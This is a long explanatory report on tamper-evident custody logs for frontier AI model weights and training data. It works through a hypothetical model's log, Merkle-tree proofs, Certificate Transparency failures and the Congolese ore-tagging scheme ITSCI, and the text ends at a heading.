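# Custody logs for frontier AI model weights and training data, and who should hold them

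## What would a custody log for an AI model record?

A custody log records, in order, who holds, copies, transfers, changes or destroys something, in a form that lets a reader detect any later alteration. Police keep such logs for evidence, and companies and customs offices keep versions for medicines, minerals, tobacco and freight. For AI, the log would track the files containing the trained model and the data used to train it.

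The usual definition of chain of custody comes from evidence handling. NIST's *Chain of Custody*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, covers each person who handled the item, the date and time of collection or transfer, and the purpose of the transfer. NIST's *Chain Of Custody*, an entry in the agency's forensic lexicon, continues the record until the item's "final return or disposal". CISA's *Chain of Custody* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency, extends the practice to organisations and digital assets.

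### The files and their custodians

A large AI model is stored mostly as a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer starts with random values and adjusts them over many thousands of steps, each time improving the model's predictions on a batch from the training corpus, the documents and other data it trains on. The developer also saves checkpoints, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as snapshots of the parameters at specific points in training or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). One training run can leave dozens of checkpoints, and the late ones are nearly as capable as the finished model.

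Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model with the weights already in hand cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments). Those figures are old, but the gap between training and running costs is why someone would steal the weights.

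A custodian is a party that holds a copy of the weights or data, or controls access to one. The developer is the first custodian. Developers that rent computers also place copies on a cloud provider's machines. Outside evaluators and government testers often just send questions to the model remotely and never receive the weights, though some tests need more access. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI, commits developers to give evaluators access to a model's internal workings where appropriate, and to weigh the security risk of doing so. Customers usually have only remote access too, and a party that only sends questions is not a custodian.

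There are exceptions. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model on its own chips. Running a model requires its weights, so a copy must be on government hardware. Researchers at two other US weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia, share the machine, according to OpenAI's *US Department of Energy collaboration*. Los Alamos is the custodian of that copy because it runs the computer, and the researchers at the other laboratories are users.

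### Seven entries for one model

A hypothetical model, Heron, with 2 trillion parameters stored at one byte each would be a 2-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Creating, accessing, copying, transferring, modifying or deleting that file is a custody event, and each event produces one entry in the log.

An entry identifies the file by its hash, a short fixed-length value computed from the file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The table gives only the first four characters of each hash. The signatures are digital, which means that only the holder of a secret key can produce one and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

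| No. | Time | Event | File hash | From | To | Purpose | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, 09:12 | Creation | a41f | Training cluster | Developer's store | Final checkpoint of training | Developer |
| 2 | 5 March, 14:40 | Copy | a41f | Developer | Cloud provider | Second site for research and backup | Developer, cloud provider |
| 3 | 9 March, 10:05 | Loan | a41f | Developer | Evaluator | Safety tests, 20 working days | Developer, evaluator |
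| 4 | 20 March, 18:31 | Fine-tuning | a41f → 7c09 | Developer | Developer | Training to follow instructions | Developer |
| 5 | 2 April, 11:17 | Compression | 7c09 → e2b6 | Developer | Developer | Half a byte per parameter, cheaper to run | Developer |
| 6 | 6 April, 08:00 | Deployment | e2b6 | Developer | Cloud provider | Serving customers | Developer, cloud provider |
| 7 | 7 April, 16:22 | Deletion | a41f | Evaluator | None | End of loan | Evaluator, developer |

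The "from" and "to" columns come from the paper forms that travel with physical goods, and they fit digital files badly. A crate leaves the warehouse when a wholesaler ships it, but the developer still has Heron after sending it to the evaluator. By the end of the table, five files exist. The developer and the cloud provider each hold a41f and e2b6, and the developer also holds 7c09. Together the files take up 8 terabytes. No single line gives the total, so a reader has to add up the entries to find it.

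Entries 4 and 5 each list two hashes because the new file's hash has no visible relation to the old one. The arrow shows that e2b6 descends from a41f.

Someone also has to decide how detailed the log should be. Entry 6 is one line, but the cloud provider will spread that file over many machines and load it into memory again whenever one restarts. Recording every load would fill the log with routine events, but recording only handovers between companies would miss the kind of copy a security team most wants to know about, such as a spare that an engineer puts on a research server.

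### Custody and provenance

Custody is about who has a thing, and provenance is about how somebody made it. The words often appear together in writing on AI, but custody records and provenance records differ a good deal in content and size.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), an account of further training on the DeepSeek-V4 family of models, describes a working provenance system. The software writes a manifest, a small descriptive file, at each of five stages: two rounds of training, file conversion, deployment, and testing. One copy stays beside the output and another goes to a central registry, so a later user can trace a set of weights back to the run that produced it. The system does not record how many copies of the weights exist or who holds them.

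Provenance records can also be much more detailed. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists what a full record of training might store at every step, including the weights before and after the update, the gradients (the computed directions of adjustment), the random seeds and the batch of data. For Heron, a run of 100,000 steps would produce 200,000 terabytes of weights alone. A custody entry takes up perhaps a few hundred bytes because it records much less. Entry 4, for example, identifies the file before and after fine-tuning but records nothing about what the fine-tuning taught the model.

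### Four properties of a record

People who call a log "secure" or "verifiable" may mean any of four properties, and a log can have some without the others.

A record may be *unaltered since entry*, meaning that nobody has changed, for example, the date of the evaluator's loan. Cryptography works well for this, using hash structures called Merkle trees and outside witnesses who countersign the state of the log.

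A record may be *entered by the named party*, meaning, for example, that an evaluator's signature on a log entry was made with the evaluator's key. Checking this is mostly a solved problem, as long as nobody has stolen the key.

A record may be *true when entered*. If the evaluator signs entry 7 but forgets a nightly backup that still contains Heron, the entry is false, even though the signature is genuine and nobody has changed the entry since.

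A record may also be *complete*. Suppose that on 12 March an engineer copies a41f to a spare server and tells no one. Every line in the table can be unaltered, properly signed and true, but the count of five files is wrong. CISA warns that if the chain of custody is broken or incomplete, others can question an asset's integrity and its owner may be unable to prove it.

The value of a custody log for an AI model depends on how accurate and complete it is. Mathematical methods give strong guarantees about what happens to an entry after someone writes it, but they do very little to ensure that the person recorded events truthfully, or recorded them at all.

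### What the log would be for

How much an incomplete log matters depends on what the reader uses it for. Tampering is the easiest thing to check for. *AI Integrity* describes attackers who swap legitimate weights for poisoned ones. Before loading Heron, the cloud provider can compute the file's hash and compare it with the one in entry 6. If they differ, somebody has changed the file. This works even if a dozen other copies went unlogged. But if somebody poisoned the model before entry 1, the hashes will match and the check will miss it.

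Theft is harder to record because thieves do not make log entries. By 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing cases at Meta and Mistral. A log can help afterwards by narrowing the search for the source. If a41f turns up on a public website in late March, investigators have three custodians to check; if e2b6 turns up in May, they have only two. This inference is less reliable if the log is incomplete, and changing a single bit of a stolen file changes its hash, so the file would no longer match its entry.

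A third use is to show a regulator or a treaty partner that a developer has kept to a rule. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes this for advanced chips, with a paper trail that assigns responsibility for a diverted chip to its latest holder and random audits that test the register. The rule gives every company in the chain a reason to watch the next one. It works less well for Heron, because two parties hold the same file from 5 March and three from 9 March, so "latest holder" no longer identifies the party at fault. When the log is meant to show compliance, the developer writing it also has a motive to leave things out, which it mostly lacks when investigating a theft from itself.

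A publisher who sues over training data may want to know whether a book was in the corpus, and where and when the developer got it. Developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from aggregators, as RAND noted, so they control it less exclusively than they control weights. A log entry for a corpus can show that a particular file existed by a certain date, but not that the developer trained on that file and nothing else. Security agencies already advise signed ledgers for training data, though weights have received most of the attention.

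### What developers keep now

RAND's 2024 report is the main early attempt to specify what a developer should record about its weights. It drew on interviews with more than 30 experts and defined five security levels based on the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What RAND added on records and copies |
|---|---|---|
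| 1 | Amateurs | A log of which account accessed the weights, and when |
| 2 | Professional but opportunistic attackers | All sensitive interactions go into a "write-but-no-edit" system; the developer blocks non-compliant copies or searches for them regularly |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy; the developer records it |
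| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware protection prevents anyone from editing the logs |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Outside production, weights stay on a fully isolated network, and everyone's access is supervised |

The level 2 text allows for "multiple untracked copies" inside a company's network. RAND recommended centralising all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, which it called a prerequisite for many other forms of control. Nobody can monitor a copy they do not know about, and one badly protected copy can undo the protection of all the others.

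At level 3, RAND tried to slow unrecorded copying. One option was to let approved researchers run any code on the weights but take out only 1 gigabyte of results a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, a single dishonest researcher would need about 167 years to copy Heron's 2 terabytes. All 50 together would need 40 months, or 20 for the compressed version. Some experts thought output limits were an excellent tool that need not hamper legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would ruin that work.

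RAND wrote its report for developers guarding their own property against theft, and left the protection of training data and the detection of tampering mostly to others. RAND's later tool, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, does cover tampering. In it, RAND recommends checking weights by hash and digital signature and keeping a central inventory of production models, which would leave out most checkpoints.

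RAND's security levels are still used to assess AI companies. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relays a Financial Times report from December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their practices, said that neither had fully reached that level. An overall grade does not show which measures are missing, but level 3 is the lowest level at which RAND asked for recorded approval of every full copy, so it would be rash to assume that either company has a complete list of copies.

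The EU code contains the closest thing to a custody record that developers have agreed to keep. Its security appendix calls for "accountability over all copies" of unreleased weights, through a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores them, with alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the voluntary code, and xAI as a signatory to its safety and security chapter. Meta is not listed. The registry is an inventory that the developer keeps in-house. It would show where Heron is stored today, but not necessarily how it got there or who signed for it.

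No frontier developer appears to have published a custody log for its weights or announced that it shares one with an outside body, though private arrangements may exist. Developers do publish safety policies, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that each one it reviews includes a commitment to secure weights against theft by increasingly sophisticated adversaries. A company could keep that commitment without showing anyone a record.

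Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct one either. *Silent Updates* (2026) sets out a test of whether a developer's latest public safety evaluation matches the model it now serves. Outsiders can make the match only if the evaluation names a unique version and gives enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and customers can still reach that version. Even then, they must rely on the developer's own version label, because they cannot access the weights to compute a hash. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the same difficulty after an accident, when the provider may have changed or retired the model before investigators arrive. It proposes that the provider snapshot and sign the deployed weights and the fine-tuning data. For Heron, that would mean a signed statement that the file serving customers on a given day was e2b6.

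## How does a tamper-evident log work, and what does it prove?

A signed statement that model e2b6 was serving customers on a given day is weak evidence if the company storing the statement can later replace it with another. With a tamper-evident log, the company can still edit the log on its own disks, but a reader who kept a few dozen bytes from an earlier visit can detect the change.

### From a hash to a chain

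Many logs use the hash function SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same 32 bytes, and flipping one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output. Nobody knows a practical way to construct an input with a chosen hash, or find two different inputs with the same hash. If either became easy, these logs would stop being tamper-evident.

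The simplest such log is a hash chain. The holder hashes the first entry, joins the result to the second entry and hashes the two together, joins that result to the third entry, and so on. If eᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Each value feeds into the next, so h₇ depends on all seven of Heron's entries. If someone edits entry 3 to move the evaluator's loan from 9 March to 19 March, h₃ changes, and so does every value up to h₇.

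A chain has two practical problems. First, the holder can change an entry and recalculate all the later values, producing a new chain as well formed as the old one. Only someone who kept the old h₇ will notice, so outsiders have to keep the latest value, and the holder has to sign that value so it can't later deny having issued it. Second, checking a chain is slow. To confirm that the loan is in it, the evaluator needs h₂ and every entry after the third. With a billion entries of 300 bytes each, that could mean downloading 300 gigabytes of records about other people's activities.

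### A tree of eight entries

A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the second version of an internet specification for logging website certificates, defines how to build one. The holder hashes each entry to get a leaf, hashes the leaves together in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value remains at the top.

Heron's log has seven entries. Suppose an eighth records that a researcher at the developer opened 7c09 on 9 April. SHA-256 is tedious to calculate by hand, so the tree below uses a toy rule. The leaves are arbitrary two-digit numbers. The rule combines two values by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results, and keeping the last two digits of the sum.

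```
top                      43
                    /          \
fours            21              40
               /    \          /    \
pairs        89      22      75      45
            /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
leaves     41  38  73  29  90  15  62  37
entry       1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8
```

Entries 3 and 4, for example, give 3 × 73 + 7 × 29 = 422, so the value above them is 22. Swapping the two entries would change that value to 98, so it also depends on their order. The holder signs the top value, 43, together with the number of entries.

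The evaluator wants to know whether the log contains its loan, entry 3. It has its own copy of the entry, so it can calculate the leaf, 73. The holder sends three more values, 29, 89 and 40. The evaluator combines 73 with 29 to get 22, then 89 with 22 to get 21, then 21 with 40 to get 43. That matches the signed top value, so the entry is in the log. The three values are an inclusion proof, which lets the evaluator check its entry without seeing the other seven. If the holder had changed the loan date so that the leaf became 71, the correct top value would have been 17, and the evaluator's calculation would not have matched it.

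With only a hundred possible values, a cheat could soon find a false entry whose leaf is also 73. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, which rules out that kind of search. Laurie and colleagues also put one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

A consistency proof shows whether today's log contains everything that was in it last week, unchanged and in the same order. The cloud provider signed entry 6 on 6 April and kept the log's top value at that point. With six entries, the right-hand side of the tree held only the pair 75, so the top value was 3 × 21 + 7 × 75 = 588, or 88.

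To show that the eight-entry log extends the six-entry one, the holder sends 21, 75 and 45. The cloud provider first combines 21 and 75 to get 88, the value it kept. Then it combines 75 with 45 to get 40, and 21 with 40 to get 43, the new signed value. The same 21 and 75 went into both calculations, so the first six entries are the same in both logs. If the holder had altered the loan entry after 6 April, the 21 would have become 79, and the first calculation would have given 62 instead of 88.

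Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to an inclusion proof, so a proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂(n) hashes. For a billion entries, that is roughly 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. Even a log that recorded every time a server loaded Heron would take little computation to check.

### When the holder keeps two logs

Nothing described so far stops the holder from keeping two trees. Suppose the developer holds Heron's log and shows the evaluator and the cloud provider a version that includes the loan, but shows a regulator a version without it. Each version has valid signatures and adds new entries without changing earlier ones, so every proof passes. Laurie and colleagues concede that this deception, called a split view, defeats the audits in their specification, and conclude that readers must treat each log as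 a trusted third party.

A split view is hard to maintain, though, because once two readers have different signed values for a log of the same size, the log's holder can never produce a consistency proof that reconciles them. *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft on logs of messaging keys from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, calls such a fork "permanent and easily detectable". The two signatures are also evidence that anyone can check without trusting the accuser.

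The readers do have to compare the top values they receive. *CertLedger* (2018), a proposal for a different kind of certificate log, notes that comparison works only if enough parties take part, and if at least some of them see the genuine log and ask for a consistency proof. Browsers are badly placed to do this. They have no standard way to communicate with each other and are often behind home routers (Treitz 2026, *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*). A custody log for frontier models would have perhaps a few dozen readers who know each other, and they could compare top values by email once a week.

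That would not help a reader who is cut off from other readers. Dahlberg, in *Follow up from weekly meet*, gives the example of the locked iPhone that Apple and the FBI fought over in court in the San Bernardino case. If someone tried to load special software onto one phone in their possession, the phone could not compare what it had received with what other phones had received. The classified computer at Los Alamos that runs OpenAI's o3 is similarly cut off.

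Witnesses solve this by doing the comparison in advance. A witness stores the last top value it signed for each log. When the holder presents a new one, the witness requires a consistency proof, checks it, and countersigns. The specification *tlog cosignature* describes the resulting few lines of text, which contain the log's name, its size, its top value and the signatures. These lines can be copied with an inclusion proof onto an isolated network, where a reader can check them offline.

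The number of witnesses the holder must corrupt to show different readers different versions of the log depends on how many signatures readers require. If they accept a top value only when four of five named witnesses have signed it, two versions need eight signatures in total. At least three witnesses must then sign both, which an honest witness would never do. If readers require only three of five signatures, one corrupt witness is enough. In general, when readers require q signatures from N witnesses, the holder needs at least 2q − N corrupt ones. Readers must also agree on which witnesses to trust. If the regulator and the evaluator trust two separate groups, the holder can show each group a different tree without corrupting anyone.

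Requiring more signatures makes the log easier to stall. If four of five witnesses must sign, losing two would stop the log. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, warns of this problem where witnesses are few. There are still few witnesses. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports 15 purpose-built witness devices held by trusted custodians. One team, TrustFabric, is behind all of them, so they are less independent than 15 devices from separate teams would be.

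### What a permissioned blockchain adds

In a permissioned blockchain, each member of a fixed group of named organisations stores the whole log, and a new entry counts only once enough members have agreed on it and on its position. Standard designs with seven members keep working correctly if any two fail or cheat. A single member cannot show different readers different versions of the log (a split view), because it cannot add an entry alone.

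A blockchain's main advantage over a witnessed log is that other members also hold the data and can accept an entry that one member refuses. Witnesses already protect against split views, but they store only the top value, so they cannot restore the log if its holder loses the data. They also may never hear of an awkward entry that the holder refuses to accept. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of where cryptography and AI meet, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) identify availability and resistance to censorship as the distinctive strengths of blockchains in general.

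In exchange, every member has to run a server continuously, agree on software upgrades, and help decide who may join. Blockchains also do not keep their contents confidential unless they are encrypted. If rival developers were members, they could see from unencrypted entries how many late checkpoints of Heron exist and when its developer sent one out for testing. Encrypting the entries would hide this, but then members could not judge what they were agreeing to. Storage is less of a concern because a custody entry is only a few hundred bytes long, and the survey finds that existing systems mostly keep large items such as training data and checkpoints off the chain.

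A witnessed log would give Heron most of the protection of a blockchain at a much lower cost. A blockchain is worth the extra cost if the parties expect the log's holder to refuse to record entries.

### Certificate Transparency

The best-tested tamper-evident logging system records website certificates. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate. In it, a company called a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to the bank's web address. Browsers trust hundreds of authorities, and nearly any of them can issue a certificate for any address. In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. The owners of the affected addresses had no routine way to discover them.

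Certificate Transparency was the response. The certificate authority sends each certificate to public logs, and each log's operator returns a signed promise to add it, typically within 24 hours. The authority puts these promises inside the certificate, and major browsers reject certificates that lack them. Anyone can run a monitor, a program that checks new entries for certificates that should not have been issued.

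These logs have worked well. Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, written by the developers of Google's Chrome browser, says they revealed problems at many certificate authorities, many of which did not know about them. Treitz cites Symantec, once a major authority, whose improper certificates turned up in the logs.

Browsers require promises from more than one log, partly because a dishonest authority might collude with a log operator. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two logs for certificates valid for up to 180 days and three for longer ones, with at least two operators among them. Until 2022, one of the logs had to belong to Google. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) replaced that rule with the two-operator requirement. Browsers still have to trust the operators, of which Treitz counts seven or eight, depending on the browser. An attacker can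 choose which two to use, so the rule is safe only if at most one of all these operators is willing to cheat.

The other reason is that logs fail. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Operator promised to add a certificate and never did | 6 | 6 |
| Operator added certificates too late | 5 | 0 |
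| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Operator signed top values that contradict each other | 4 | 4 |
| Lost data | 1 | 1 |
| Entry did not match the tree | 1 | 1 |
| Compromised signing key | 1 | 1 |

The failures mostly had mundane causes, namely software that took in certificates faster than it could add them, unsuitable databases, and configuration mistakes. Ayer attributes only one failure to a security breach. Many of the broken promises came from the delay between promising an entry and adding it, and Ayer recommends that operators sign and store the new top value before promising an entry. A custody log with a few entries a day could do this easily.

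A split view produces two contradictory top values, but several operators have also produced them by accident. Izenpe did so by using the same signing key for its test log and its real one. Ayer (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, argued that this excuse could not count, because any cheating operator could claim that the second value came from a different log. Chrome agreed, and Sleevi (2016), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, announced that it would stop accepting Izenpe's log. Sleevi (2017), in *Upcoming Log Removal*, announced the same for Venafi's log, which had produced contradictory values after an outage at a cloud provider.

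A tamper-evident log can expose an error in a single bit. On 30 June 2021 a monitor downloaded 65,569,149 entries from a log called Yeti 2022, calculated the top value, and found that it did not match the signed one. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) traces the mismatch to one entry and describes flipping each bit of that entry's hash in turn until the result fitted the tree. One bit had changed, perhaps because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The operator could not repair the log, because that would have required finding an input that produced a chosen hash. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) announced the log's retirement.

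Web users noticed nothing, because every certificate also carried a promise from another log. A developer with a single custody log would have no such backup. One flipped bit would leave it with a record that fails its own check, and a regulator would have to decide whether to believe the developer's explanation. Anyone designing a custody log should require two from the start and write down what happens when one fails.

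The browser checks that the log operator promised to add the certificate, but not that it did. An operator could sign the promise and leave the certificate out, and monitors would never see the certificate because they read only the log. Treitz used software that searches for every possible attack on a protocol, and found that ordinary Certificate Transparency holds certificate authorities to account only if the log operators are honest.

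Chrome has a partial remedy. Users who opt in send Google a random sample of the certificates they encounter, and Google checks whether the logs contain them. Treitz gives the chance of detecting an attack as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that these users check a given certificate and n is the number of false certificates the attacker shows them. If p is 1 per cent, an attacker who shows 100 false certificates has a 63 per cent chance of being caught, while one who shows a single false certificate to one target has a 1 per cent chance.

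Treitz also found that readers can expose a dishonest log by comparing top values, but cannot show whether an authority cheated, because top values do not include the authority's signature. Custody logs need signatures for the same reason. If entry 3 contains only a hash, a reader can catch the log's holder altering it, but needs the full entry with the evaluator's signature to prove the evaluator's part in the loan.

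Newer designs close the gap between the promise to log an entry and the entry itself. Valsorda, who works on such logs, notes that in later systems the user's own software checks the inclusion proof. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a further step, certificates that consist mainly of an inclusion proof, so an authority cannot issue one without logging it. Google is testing the idea with real traffic and plans to bring in the first public logs in early 2027.

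### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

A log can also work as designed without anyone reading it. Millions of devices use a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare, at the address 1.1.1.1, to look up the numerical addresses of websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025.

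Fina had sent the certificates to public logs, where anybody could see them. The first appeared in February 2024, but nobody raised the alarm publicly until a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months later. By then Fina had revoked nine of the twelve, some within minutes, and Cloudflare still did not know. Two people reported the problem through Cloudflare's security programme, but staff misfiled both reports. Cloudflare finally learned of it from a message to a public mailing list on 3 September and replied 34 minutes later. Fina revoked the remaining certificates the next morning.

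Few organizations were better equipped to notice than Cloudflare, which operates certificate logs and sells a monitoring service that warns customers about this problem. But its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Cloudflare had also not turned on alerts for all of its own sites, because it had no good way to filter out the many legitimate certificates issued for them.

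Fina said that it had issued the certificates for internal testing and entered the address by mistake. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Chrome, Apple and Android did not trust Fina by default, although Microsoft did. Cloudflare called the detection lucky. Most software that looks up addresses does not require certificates to be logged, so Fina's would still have worked there if it had not logged them.

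Dahlberg argues from the incident that a working monitor, which the whole system depends on, is harder to set up than people assume. A custody log that recorded every routine load would run the same risk, because the entry for the one unexpected copy would sit among thousands that look just like it.

### What the mathematics leaves open

A well-witnessed log proves that an entry is present, that it comes before some entries and after others, and that nobody has changed it since it was added. It does not prove that the date written in the entry is correct. On 20 April the developer could add an entry dated 12 March, and the tree would show only that it came after the entries already in the log. Witnesses can narrow down when an entry was added if they date their signatures, because an entry missing from the log they signed on 19 April must have been added later.

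It also does not prove that the entry is true. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* says that "Lies can also be recorded in logs." Only someone with independent knowledge of the facts can catch a lie, and who that is depends on the entry. The owner of a web address can recognize a false certificate for it. For some software logs, anyone can rebuild the program from its published code and compare the hash. Heron's loan falls in between, because two parties signed it and either could object. The evaluator's deletion on 7 April is the hardest to check, because only the evaluator can search its own backups. The developer's signature on that entry shows only that the developer accepted the evaluator's word. Physical supply chains, where someone has to match a crate to a record, have long had the same problem.

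A true entry may still prove less than it appears to. Allen and colleagues call it a common misconception that recording a model's origins and outputs on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy. They find a "considerable gap" between the record and any assurance about the model, for several reasons. Recording that certain data went into a model does not prove that the data was used. Knowing the exact data would not be enough to predict the model's behaviour, because the training procedure and the computers also affect it. Most training involves some randomness, so repeating the run will not reproduce the same weights. Someone who has the weights still has no generally effective way to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted.

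They think a hash of the weights offers even less, because identifying a model does not show whether it deserves trust. Its one solid use, they say, is to confirm that a file is authentic and unmodified, as the cloud provider can with e2b6.

A short inclusion proof can show that an entry is in the log, but no equally short proof can show that an entry is absent from a log kept in order of arrival. A reader who wants to count the copies of Heron recorded in the log has to read all of it. A search page run by the holder is not a substitute, because this kind of log cannot prove that a search returned every match, as Transparency.dev notes.

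A receipt can expose a holder that drops a submitted entry. Suppose the evaluator submits a record of the loan and gets back a signed promise to log it. If the loan never appears in the log, the evaluator can use the promise as proof against the holder. But the engineer who copied a41f to a spare server on 12 March submitted nothing, so no receipt exists for that copy. Certificate authorities have a strong reason to log their certificates because most browsers reject unlogged ones. The engineer had no similar reason to log the spare copy of Heron, which runs just as well as the recorded copies.

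## Where do supply-chain traceability records go wrong?

Heron's unlogged copy has many precedents in the tracing of physical goods. Companies and governments have traced ore, food and medicines for years, and most problems with their records began when someone made a wrong entry or failed to make one. Later alteration of entries, which a Merkle tree would detect, has caused far fewer problems.

### The first mile

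A ledger preserves whatever someone types into it, true or false. Supply-chain specialists call this the first-mile problem because the weakest entry is often the first, made at a farm or mine with little equipment and few witnesses. Blockchain developers call it the oracle problem, after their term for a person or device that reports outside facts to a ledger. The ledger's mathematics cannot check those reports. In *Distributed Ledgers and Operations*, operations management researchers Babich and Hilary list "garbage in, garbage out" among the five main weaknesses of blockchains.

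A digital signature on an entry that reads "tag 4471, 50 kg, mine A" can bind the tag number to the rest of the entry. But only a plastic strip attaches that number to a bag, and the only evidence that the bag came from mine A is somebody's word.

### Tagging ore in central Africa

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have for decades funded themselves with ores of tin, tantalum and tungsten, metals used in phones and cars. In 2009 the International Tin Association, a trade body, set up a tagging scheme, now called the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI), to keep those groups' ore out of the market.

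*The ITSCI Laundromat* (2022), an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, describes how the ITSCI scheme traces ore from Congolese mines. The Congolese government first inspects a mine and rates it green if it finds no armed groups, no children under 15 and no pregnant women working there. A state agent at the mine seals each bag of ore with a numbered tag and writes the number, the weight and the mine in a logbook. A trader may then open the bag to clean and sort the ore, after which a second state agency seals it with a new tag. The bag then goes to an exporter and on to a smelter. Pact, an American charity, distributes the tags to officials and monitors the chain on ITSCI's behalf.

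In practice the tagging agent was often not at the mine. IPIS, a Belgian research institute, found in 2019 that 42 per cent of the mines it visited had their bags sealed elsewhere. Its 2020 survey found that agents came less than once a month to almost 40 per cent of the ITSCI mines it covered. Officials also commonly gave tags to traders to attach, against ITSCI's rules. The logbook entries for these bags look the same as any others.

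Nzibira, a trading town in South Kivu province, is the best-documented case. In the first quarter of 2021, officials there tagged 82,859 kg of ore and attributed it to seven mines. Global Witness, relying on estimates from government and industry officials, put the mines' actual output at 16,128 kg, 19 per cent of the tagged amount. In the records, 22,825 kg came from a mine called Chembeke, but Global Witness estimated its output at 348 kg and published a photograph showing it abandoned.

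Global Witness alleged that the rest came from mines the government had not approved. At one of them, Lukoma, a militia charged traders about $5 per 50 kg parcel and gave them a receipt. One interviewee said officials often saw these receipts and tagged the bags anyway.

ITSCI (2022) rejected the allegation and replied that Global Witness had compared ore from about 25 ITSCI mines with the output of only seven. This objection is serious, because the missing 66,731 kg, spread over 18 other mines, comes to 3.7 tonnes each for the quarter, which is high but possible given an average of 2.3 tonnes for the seven. However, ITSCI did not name the other mines, and its explanation does not account for the entry for Chembeke. Unless officials used that name for several sites, the records gave the wrong mine for more than 22 tonnes of ore, even if the ore came from a legitimate one. In November 2022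 Global Witness argued in *ITSCI is unwilling to address its failures* that ITSCI had failed to contest the allegations.

### Why officials tagged it anyway

The state agents who did the tagging earned very little. In the town of Nyabibwe, one agency paid its staff $50 to $100 a month and the other paid $30, so selling tags was tempting. Many officials and traders also thought false tagging was patriotic. They reasoned that if Congo refused to tag a bag, someone would smuggle it across the border, and Rwanda would tag it and collect the tax.

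ITSCI tried to prevent misuse by keeping tags in boxes with three locks. Two state agencies and the miners' cooperative each held one key, so all three had to be present to open a box. An official told Global Witness, "We estimate how much we can attribute to this or that mine", and said they then put that many tags in the box. Pact disputed this, saying ITSCI's own estimates of mine output determined how many tags it gave out. If the official's account is right, the three locks failed because all three keyholders wanted the same thing. A custody log that needs signatures from both the developer and the evaluator has the same weakness whenever both would prefer not to record a mistake.

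ITSCI's income also depends on tagging, since companies pay a levy on tagged ore. Global Witness called this a perverse incentive. ITSCI answered that nobody profits from extra volume, because it operates at cost and carries any surplus into the next year. Even so, a scheme that turned away most of the ore would lose most of its levy income and still have to pay its staff.

Traceability schemes also have to decide how much to tell the people they check. ITSCI does not share its estimates of mine output with local officials, and Global Witness complained that the officials therefore could not judge whether a delivery was plausible. ITSCI said it had learned to be careful because reported production tended to rise to whatever maximum people believed it would accept. Both have a point, since honest officials could use an alarm threshold to help spot suspicious deliveries, but cheats could use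 it to stay just below the limit. An AI developer would face the same problem if it told staff how many gigabytes they could move before the security team looked.

ITSCI also could not watch everything itself. It had 120 permanent field staff for about 2,500 sites, or one person for every 21. It reported 1,325 incidents in 2021, of which 876 concerned the chain of custody, such as misused tags or implausible quantities. ITSCI offered the number as proof of openness, which is fair, but a count of detected incidents is a poor guide to how many went undetected.

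### The ore trade since 2022

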